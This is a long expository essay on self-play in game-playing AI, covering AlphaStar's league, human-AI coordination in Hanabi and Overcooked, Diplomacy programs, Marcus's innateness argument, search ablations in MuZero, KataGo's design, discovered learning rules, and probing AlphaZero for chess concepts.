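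*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that even Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy in the proof signals an identification number through its early moves, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's early moves, looks up in a table which of the two should win, and then plays accordingly. No sensible player behaves like this, so the theorem leaves open whether strong players form cycles too.

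"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that games people enjoy have this shape, where height is strength and width is the number of playing styles at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is a point because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is very wide, and the shape narrows again near the upper end because style matters less there and skill matters more.

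Czarnecki and colleagues found this spinning-top shape in all nine games they examined, including Connect Four, a 3-by-3 version of Go and StarCraft. For most of the games, they created about a thousand players by varying how far each one searched ahead. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical size, nearly all reached the best strategy available. No population was large enough in an artificial game made up only of cycles, while a population of one was enough in an artificial game without cycles.

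This would explain how AlphaZero could do without a population. Tree search makes even a poorly trained network play fairly well, so the learner starts above the widest part of the top and has fewer cycles to deal with. Starting from human games has the same effect. The evidence is weaker for full-sized games, because players who differ in how far they search will almost inevitably differ in overall strength, which favours a transitive pattern, and results from a 3-by-3 board may not carry over to a 19-by-19 one. Real Go also has at least one cycle at a high level of play, since Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beats the superhuman KataGo but loses to most amateurs.

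### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II, a war game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, has both strong cycles and hidden information. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against a mixture of past opponents, failed to produce strong agents there, so the company used a league.

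In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained twelve agents side by side for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat every other agent. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, because even one trick that worked forced the main agents to learn to counter it. The league regularly stored frozen copies of all twelve agents as further opponents and had almost 900 of these copies by the end.

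Main agents played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and half against past members of the league. Most of the rest were against old opponents that they had forgotten how to beat. To avoid wasting games on easy wins, the league picked each past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^k, where x is the agent's win rate against it and k is a constant. With k = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent therefore plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in 1%.

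This rule can also waste games if the opponents are so strong that the agent always loses. Struggling agents therefore used x × (1 − x) instead, which also determines the slope of the Elo curve. The three opponents above would then get 18%, 50% and 32% of the games, with the equal one getting the most.

AlphaStar finished with a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study it and prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't measure how easily someone could exploit it in repeated play.

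They also tested the parts of the method separately, on one map with one race and a shorter training run. Main agents on their own reached an Elo rating of 1,540, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519, nearly as high as main agents trained against a mixture of opponents, but they forgot more of how to beat their past versions. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents trained against the mixture.

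AlphaStar did not start from random play. Each agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the agents paid a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. In some games they also earned a reward for following the opening plan of a randomly chosen human game. The tests show how much this mattered:

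| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as a starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent scored below the "Very Easy" computer opponent that comes with StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight reasonably well with ground troops, for example, will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often. The learning rule then makes it less likely to build aircraft, long before it could discover what they are good for. An equal opponent doesn't help, because it has no aircraft either. Human games show the agent strategies that it would almost never reach by small improvements.

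The tests used limited training, so they can't rule out that self-play from scratch would eventually succeed. They do show that human data contributed far more than the league did in this set-up. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at a simplified version of the video game Dota 2, used no human games, but its designers wrote detailed intermediate rewards by hand and kept a pool of past opponents. The Generals.io agent later needed neither. But that game offers fewer than 5,000 moves per turn even on the largest board, which probably makes useful strategies much easier to find by chance. Complex games therefore don't always require a league, and StarCraft only weakly supports the idea that a simple rule and an equal opponent are enough.

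### Partners instead of opponents

The minimax argument, which makes it safe to assume a perfect opponent, fails when the players share a goal. Carroll and colleagues give a second small game, in which both players receive the same score. The program chooses its move as if its partner will play perfectly, so it takes the branch where they can score 8. The human partner then makes a mistake, and they score 1, the worst result in the game.

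A shared goal can also have several equally good solutions. Drivers are safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but they can crash if some keep left and others keep right. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a player following one equilibrium loses nothing if the opponent follows another. When the goal is shared, self-play settles on one solution more or less by accident, and because both players are the same program, nothing in training favours a solution that anyone else would recognise.

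The problem is severe in the card game Hanabi. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited number of hints to help one another play the cards in the right order. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, a code that no human would guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a leading self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 when a program played with itself, but averaged only about 2.5 when programs from separate training runs played together.

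Hu and colleagues' remedy relies on the five colours in Hanabi being interchangeable. During training they shuffled the names of the colours for one of the partners, so a private code such as "red means play your newest card" stopped working. Separately trained programs then averaged about 15 with each other and scored almost as well as before when playing with themselves. In a small trial with 20 people, the new program scored about 16 and the ordinary self-play program about 9. The learning rule and the game had not changed, so the low scores came from the choice of partner in training.

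Carroll and colleagues ran their main experiment on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points, and they serve as many as they can in 400 time steps. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens, then trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model was available as a partner for training other agents, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human in the tests.

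Self-play agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the simulated human was a worse cook than the agent's own copy. But self-play agents also scored far below an agent trained directly with the simulated human, which showed what score was possible with that partner. An agent that started in self-play and gradually switched to practising with the other imitation model came much closer to that score. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

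Training with a population of self-play agents doesn't automatically prepare a program to cooperate with people, because efficient agents don't do the things people do for reasons other than efficiency. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every competent self-play agent makes onion soup, so a program that trains with them never encounters a partner who prefers tomatoes. When a human partner starts a tomato soup, the program's plan fails.

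Later methods therefore create variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains a set of agents with incompatible habits and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. In one kitchen, with 25 human users, the new agent was the only program to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

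The most recent work varies the kitchens as well. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a population of self-play agents on a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. Even these agents formed conventions. When holding an onion below a pot, for example, some tended to walk left and others to turn to the pot. The researchers then trained a new agent with this population as its partners, and also trained it to predict what would happen next, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

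In a simpler task, where two players must meet at the same goal, a self-play agent trained on many layouts coped well with new ones but got only about half the new agent's score when the partner was new too. In *Overcooked*, 73 people played with the new agent and five other agents in two kitchens that weren't in its training. The new agent earned the highest scores, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. None of its training partners was human or had learned from human games, so self-play can produce the partners needed to train a more cooperative agent, as long as that agent doesn't train only with itself. The gap has clearly narrowed, but it would be premature to call it closed, because the study compares the agent with other programs and doesn't show that it is as good a partner as another person.

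### Seven players

Adding players removes the guarantee even if one player's gain is always someone else's loss. Two players can help each other at the expense of a third, and a strategy that was safe against any single opponent may lose to an alliance. Self-play may still work well without a proof. Pluribus, a program that learned poker by playing against copies of itself, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, though poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

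The board game Diplomacy depends on cooperation. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and reveal their moves simultaneously. An army usually needs another army's support to advance, so players rely on allies, who may betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can show their intentions only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, France against Austria, as one might hope in a zero-sum game. When they trained it from scratch on the seven-player game, they found evidence that its way of playing was incompatible with that of programs that had started from human games. It had apparently settled into a different equilibrium, and they concluded that self-play alone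 may not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy. In StarCraft, human games had helped the learner find good strategies. In Diplomacy, the learner also learns from them which of several workable ways of playing the other people are using.

The same group's next program, Diplodocus (2022), chose policies that maximise:

expected value − λ × (distance from a policy that imitates humans)

The constant λ sets how closely the program follows human play. The formula resembles the one for magnetic mirror descent but uses human play, rather than random play, as the reference policy. In a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus each averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games.

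*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta, 2022) presented Cicero, which played the full game, including private negotiations in English. Cicero had to be tied to human behaviour both to predict what people would do and to talk to them in a language they understood. A language that emerged from self-play would have been as unintelligible to them as the Hanabi hints. Cicero therefore learned to write from human messages, and its planning stayed close to human play. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

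## What was supplied besides the rule

Cicero and AlphaStar depended on records of human play. AlphaGo Zero used none, and DeepMind's paper described it as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) replied that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built a great deal into the program before its first game.

### Marcus's argument

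Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a program, "innate" means supplied by the designers before training began. A blank slate would have no r or k, its a would do little more than adjust weights in response to rewards, and everything else would come from e.

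AlphaGo Zero had all four. DeepMind's programmers wrote its tree search, which adds to both a and r because it requires a search procedure and a format for storing the tree. They gave the program the rules and the layout of the board. They chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, so a shape learned in one corner can be recognized anywhere. They built in the fact that rotated and reflected positions are equivalent, and they set the number of layers, the learning rate and much else. Most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

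Marcus compared this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, tree search or game-specific tricks. He assumed that this program could not have mastered Go unaltered, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the additional structure. The inference is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure.

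AlphaZero was not literally a blank slate, and Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge they had given it. Besides the rules and a network matched to the board, the list includes the typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the amount of random noise in the search, and a maximum length after which chess and shogi games count as draws. It is harder to determine how much each part contributed and whether a program could do without it.

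Marcus thought that general intelligence would need more innate machinery than this. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, he proposed ten candidates:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations, which combine parts as an equation does
- operations over variables, such as "double x", which work for any x
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as knights in general and this particular knight
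- ways to represent sets, locations, routes, paths of movement, obstacles, and individuals that persist over time
- a way of representing what objects allow one to do with them
- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, meaning that a pattern stays the same pattern when it moves
- a capacity for weighing costs against benefits

He later added that he should have included time. LeCun's answer was that none of the ten had to be innate.

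AlphaZero gives LeCun some support, since it evidently plays superhuman chess without most of the machinery on Marcus's list. Its designers built in translational invariance through convolution, locations through the grid, and the exact consequences of each move through the rules, but little else from the list. For example, the input shows which squares hold a knight but doesn't track which knight is which.

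Marcus drew his list from research on infants and on human thought, and he argued that success with little machinery on one kind of task shows only that the same machinery may work on similar tasks. He expected AlphaZero's machinery to suffice for two-player, zero-sum, turn-based games with perfect information and no chance, but doubted it would go much further. Programs have since mastered Stratego and Generals.io, where players can't see everything, but their designers changed the method to do it.

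### Which parts later programs did without

The board symmetries were the first piece of supplied knowledge to be removed. Marcus objected that even leaving them out required human knowledge, since chess lacks the symmetries of Go and assuming them would have done harm there. But AlphaZero also left them out for Go, where they would have helped, so its designers did not have to decide this separately for each game.

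Much the same is true of the settings. DeepMind had used an automatic procedure to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, while AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of noise. Somebody still had to find good settings once, and Rudolph and colleagues' thousands of training runs showed how badly a sound method can perform with the wrong ones.

MuZero then learned its own substitute for the rules during search, although the real game still enforced them.

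The importance of convolution is harder to judge. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if AlphaZero worked as well after comparable training without convolution or something similar. Silver and colleagues had noted that convolution suits chess less well than Go. In chess, the same pattern can mean different things in different places, because a pawn's options depend on its rank, and distant squares matter, because a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero's success at chess suggests that convolution doesn't have to suit the game closely. When the researchers replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, the final result was almost identical and training was only slightly slower.

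Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has since switched from convolutional networks to transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. Convolution is therefore not necessary. This does not refute Marcus's prediction, however, because the transformers trained on games that earlier convolutional versions had helped to produce, and their designers also adapted them to the chessboard.

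The tree search pleased Marcus most. He and other nativists, who hold that much of the mind is innate, had long argued that children need innate machinery for handling tree structures to learn language. Now DeepMind, despite its vast resources, had been unable to master complex board games without building in trees. DeepNash later reached the top three at Stratego without tree search, so this is no longer true of every complex board game. The strongest Go and chess programs still search, but a program can use search to learn, to play or for both, and these uses differ considerably in importance.

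### When planning helps

To separate them, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's search and retrained it (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*). They used eight tasks: two Atari games, the small maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated bodies to control. One was Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that MuZero had to swing upright.

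Like AlphaZero, MuZero uses search during training to set the policy targets and to choose moves, which determine the situations it learns from. After training, it uses search to choose moves in actual play. The researchers tested different combinations of these uses and scored them on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

| Use of the full search | Median score |
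|---|---|
| None (training targets from one-step lookahead) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Providing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Once the network had learned from search, it could usually play nearly as well without it. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go, where the network still depended strongly on search in the final test.

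The search did not have to be deep, either. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that strong performance on some tasks may require no planning, and they suspected that many popular tests of planning programs don't require much reasoning. Search may look dispensable partly because researchers have tested it on tasks that hardly need it, so the results are weaker evidence against Marcus than they first appear.

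Search was also of little use without good learned judgement. The researchers replaced MuZero's search with one that tried every move in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy favoured. Scores collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. This was probably because the program had little experience of where the moves its policy seldom chose would lead, so its value estimates for them were poor.

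Hamrick and colleagues tested the common argument that planning should help in unfamiliar situations because an agent with a model can work out what to do there. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then gave them new ones. With the learned model, more search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then lowered them sharply as errors in the model accumulated. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what an agent reached by training on the new mazes directly.

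Planning alone was therefore insufficient for strong generalisation. Search can't compensate for a learned policy and values that fail in a new maze, and if they work there, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. This result gives little support to either side of the innateness debate, because neither the powerful general algorithm built into the program nor its experience made it flexible.

### What KataGo's extra structure saved

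Researchers can also add knowledge back to a system and measure how much less training it needs. Wu (2019) did this in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* with KataGo, which starts from random play and doesn't learn from human games.

Wu added some Go-specific facts to the network's input, including how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones has and whether a player can capture stones in a ladder, a forced chase that may run across the whole board. AlphaZero's network had to learn such things from the positions of the stones.

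AlphaZero learns to estimate a position's value only from final results, so if it loses a game by misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show which corner it misjudged. KataGo therefore also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board. After the same loss, its ownership errors are largest in the misjudged corner, so the gradients mainly correct its predictions for that corner.

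Other changes would work in many games. KataGo runs a full search on only a quarter of its training moves and a much shorter one on the rest. The policy learns from the full searches, and the shorter ones allow more games to be finished, which improves the value estimate. KataGo also uses global pooling, which gives the network a summary of the whole board. Convolution alone does this poorly because each detector covers only a small area.

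Wu then repeated the first two days or so of training with one component missing each time:

| Component | Approximate speed-up from including it |
|---|---|
| Predictions of ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two small endgame shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of the search | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
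| Forced trials of unlikely moves, removed again from the training targets | 1.25 times |

If the speed-ups multiply, they come to about 9.1, with the two Go-specific components accounting for a factor of 2.6 and the four general ones for 3.6. The total reduction in computation was larger. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation, the equivalent of 1.4 years on one GPU compared with 74 for ELF. Wu thought the short test runs understated the value of several components, and that differences in engineering probably explained some of the remaining gap.

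KataGo still learned without the Go-specific inputs and shortcuts. After the same amount of training, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, which would score about 72% against it. Hand-made knowledge of this kind speeds up learning but is not necessary if the designer has enough computers.

But a large enough saving can decide whether a project succeeds. In StarCraft, agents that trained without human games had learned almost nothing useful by the end of the tests. Marcus claimed that the right starting structure makes problems learnable within realistic limits on computing and data. KataGo's results support this version of his claim.

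### Computation and hand-written rewards

Playing strength also rises fairly steadily with computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, from when a program began to improve until it played perfectly. A program with twice its opponent's computation would therefore win roughly two games in three. The pattern on small boards predicted the results on larger ones. Jones also found that a program with ten times more training needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to perform equally well, which fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that training can provide much of the benefit of search.

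Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago in 2022. Playing strength followed a power law in network size, so multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplied strength by the same amount, as long as computation was not the limit. The exponents were almost the same in both games. Neumann and Gros extrapolated to Go and chess and suggested that DeepMind's networks had been too small for the computation spent on them.

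These are small games with exact rules, which a program can play as often as its owners can afford. OpenAI Five applied self-play to Dota 2, a much bigger game. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and the program made some 20,000 decisions in that time, so the final result carries very little information about any one of them. OpenAI's researchers therefore added smaller rewards for things like collecting gold, killing enemies, staying alive and destroying buildings, which they could choose only because they already knew what tends to win.

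They also trained an agent on an easier version of the game, one player against one, with a reward only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly than with the hand-written rewards and reached a semi-professional standard, well short of their best one-against-one program. The hand-written rewards mostly saved time, as KataGo's ownership predictions did, though nobody knows whether the slower agent would eventually have caught up.

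Even with this help, OpenAI Five needed far more practice than a human professional. By OpenAI's count, it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years over ten months of training by the time it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over three years of play.

Later programs have succeeded without symmetries, exact rules, search or intermediate rewards, though rarely without all four at once. All the successful programs described so far had an enormous supply of games, a clear score at the end of each game and a network suited to its input.

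### Forty-four million games

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games, about 400 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for thirty years (about 110,000).

The ratio is rough, and it is partly unfair as a comparison because the program ended up far stronger than any human. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which was already much better than the best human players, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If it generated games at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million by then, which lowers the ratio to about 170. KataGo's entire run in Go took 4.2 million games, or 38 times the human figure, so better design can close much of the gap. On the other hand, the count leaves out the 800 simulations that AlphaZero ran before every training move. It also leaves out what people learn from books, lessons and studying other people's games.

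One reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. People start learning chess with brains that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a program that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its own games.

Marcus called this one of the weakest rejoinders he had heard. He argued that if evolution counts as learning, the word "learning" covers what both sides of the debate have in mind and no longer distinguishes them. In his view, evolution is a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge, so it can't be an alternative to such machinery.

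The evolution reply shows that the number of games is a poor way to compare a brain's learning rule with AlphaZero's, but it relies on Marcus's point that a newborn child is not a blank slate. It also doesn't explain how what evolution supplied helps people learn chess. Evolution never selected anyone for chess, so whatever it contributed must be general enough to help with a game invented long afterwards, whereas AlphaZero's built-in structure is tied to one board and one set of rules.

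The reply supports only a claim about origins. Variation and selection are a simple process, and given enough time they produced complicated learners. This is a reason to think that simple processes can build the machinery for complex cognition, but not that an individual could acquire complex cognition in one lifetime without that machinery.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

Researchers have since built a small version of this arrangement, in which one learning process produces the rule for another. People had devised the standard rules by hand over many years. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value estimates. Their method discovered a rule on simple tasks, such as moving around a grid, and that rule also worked on Atari games.

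Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describe a far larger attempt. They replaced a hand-written loss with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. The agent also makes extra predictions to which the designers assigned no meaning, so that a use for them can emerge during the discovery process.

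The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule. Many agents learn with it at the same time, each in its own game. The researchers measure how well the agents do and calculate a gradient, which gives the change to the meta-network that would have made them do better. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

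"Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" describes a rule, Disco57, that was discovered on 57 Atari games and tested on two collections of games not used in its discovery. Adding those collections to the training set produced a second rule, Disco103. The paper reports that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and that a larger and more varied set of games produced a better rule. The extra predictions, which had no set meaning at the start, also came to anticipate useful things. Some predicted large rewards, and others predicted how uncertain the policy's choice of action would soon be.

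Disco103 is a network that nobody can write out as an equation on one page, so it is not simple in the sense of being short. It has a memory that persists from one update to the next, so the rule behaves differently as training goes on. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls its workings an uninspected black box and examined what the memory does. In Catch, a very small test game, agents learned well at every reward scale Luo tried, from a thousandth of the normal size to a thousand times it. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, they no longer learned well with rewards below the normal size. The memory apparently makes some of the adjustments for reward scale that a human designer would otherwise have to make.

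Disco103 seems unlikely to have a compact formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that symbolic forms scale poorly to learning rules with a memory or many inputs, and Disco103 has both.

The rule does better on the second sense of "simple", assuming little about the task, because the same frozen rule can train agents with quite different inputs and sets of actions. But people designed the 103 games that shaped it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to remove that help by discovering a rule on sixteen games generated by random neural networks. That rule outperformed an untrained meta-network on all 26 test games, but it scored below DQN, the hand-written algorithm behind DeepMind's early Atari program, on all six games that people had designed. Gaspard had far less computing power than DeepMind and ran the discovery only once, so it remains open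 whether random games could produce a competitive rule.

DQN also outscored Disco103 on four of those six games. The agents were much smaller than those DeepMind used and did not learn from images, so the comparison is weak evidence about Disco103 at its best, but it does suggest that the discovered rule isn't better everywhere. Luo also tested both programs on Catch, reversing the controls halfway through training. DQN recovered slightly better when both stored the same amount of past experience to learn from again. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better when the amounts differed, so its apparent advantage came from how much experience the experimenter had let each program store, not from the learning rule.

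The discovery was far from simple in the third sense, that of needing little computation. Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core.

The procedure that found the rule is still short. People wrote it, and it consists mostly of familiar gradient updates to a network that serves as a learning rule. So a simple procedure did produce a sophisticated learner, as the evolution reply would predict. But each new agent that trains with Disco103 starts with the results of billions of steps of other agents' experience.

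## What the trained networks compute

Disco103 is hard to inspect because the rule is stored in a network's weights, and so is AlphaZero's chess skill. The chess network that DeepMind's researchers later examined has more than 20 million adjustable numbers, none of them labelled. As in the counter game, match results can't show whether a player uses concepts or has memorised its moves, so researchers have to examine the network itself.

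A network processes a position in layers. Each layer uses its weights to turn one list of numbers into another, which it passes on. These numbers, called activations, vary by position, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. If AlphaZero has anything like a concept of a threatened queen, some pattern in its activations should be present when a queen is under threat and absent when it isn't.

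### Reading chess concepts off AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such patterns with probes. A probe is a small model that tries to read a chosen concept off the activations. For a concept with a numerical value, theirs computes:

estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations after a given layer, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training the probe changes only w and b, not AlphaZero. A penalty pushes most of the weights in w to zero, which keeps the probe simple. A more powerful probe could itself compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

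McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts, including mobility, king safety and threats, from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, and wrote another 116 themselves. For numerical concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others.

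They scored these probes by r², which compares the probe's squared errors with the errors from always guessing the concept's average value, also squared. A perfect probe scores 1. Suppose a concept has the values −2, 0, 0 and 2 in four positions, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1. The probe's squared errors add up to 2, compared with 8 for guessing the average, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The board already contains all the information needed to work out every concept, so the network can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't learn to predict any target it was given. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the board. From the tenth layer onwards, the probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position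 had an r² above 0.75.

Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and did so more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network computes at least one move ahead before any tree search begins.

AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's evaluation function evaluate positions in similar but not identical ways. The team examined the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's score were furthest out. In all twelve that the probe scored too favourably for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture.

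Some concepts never became readable from the network's activations, and a disproportionate number of those involved pawns. The probe's design may explain this, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the probe is penalized for using many activations at once.

### The order in which the concepts appeared

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on copies of the network saved during training, which showed when the changes occurred. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000 of a million. Standard opening moves also emerged early, mostly between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

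The researchers then did the reverse and tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position from human concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. When the researchers used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weight for each piece ended up close to its conventional value in chess books.

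The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, provided a partly independent check on these measurements. Before he saw them, he studied random samples of 100 games between successive versions of the network. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps lost to the one at 32,000 mainly because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This order, with material before king safety, agrees well with the one from the probes.

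Like a human beginner, AlphaZero learned about material first, but its openings did not follow the history of human chess. Most of the earliest recorded games open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, notes that nothing in AlphaZero's objective encouraged humanlike play, so the concepts it shares with people probably reflect what is useful in chess. However, the researchers could find only the concepts they looked for.

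### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

A probe finds a correlation between a network's activations and a concept. In the counter game, a probe trained to detect "multiple of three" would work just as well on a network that had stored only a list of losing numbers. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in chess, where a probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept.

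Even if the network represents the concept, later layers may not use it. Threats, for example, were easiest to decode in an early layer and much harder to decode in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or it may have kept it in a form that a simple probe can't decode. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to vary that concept and see what happens to the output. Changing the board often changes other things too. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can instead alter the activations directly, but this may create a combination of activations that never occurs in real play, and the network's response to it may mean little.

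### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lack. They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a concept that could explain the preference. They represented the concept as a list of weights, v, and chose the smallest v for which:

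v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the inferior line)

at every step of the two lines. "Smallest" here means that the sizes of the weights add up to as little as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

This produces a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. To separate learning the concept from general improvement, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the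 candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

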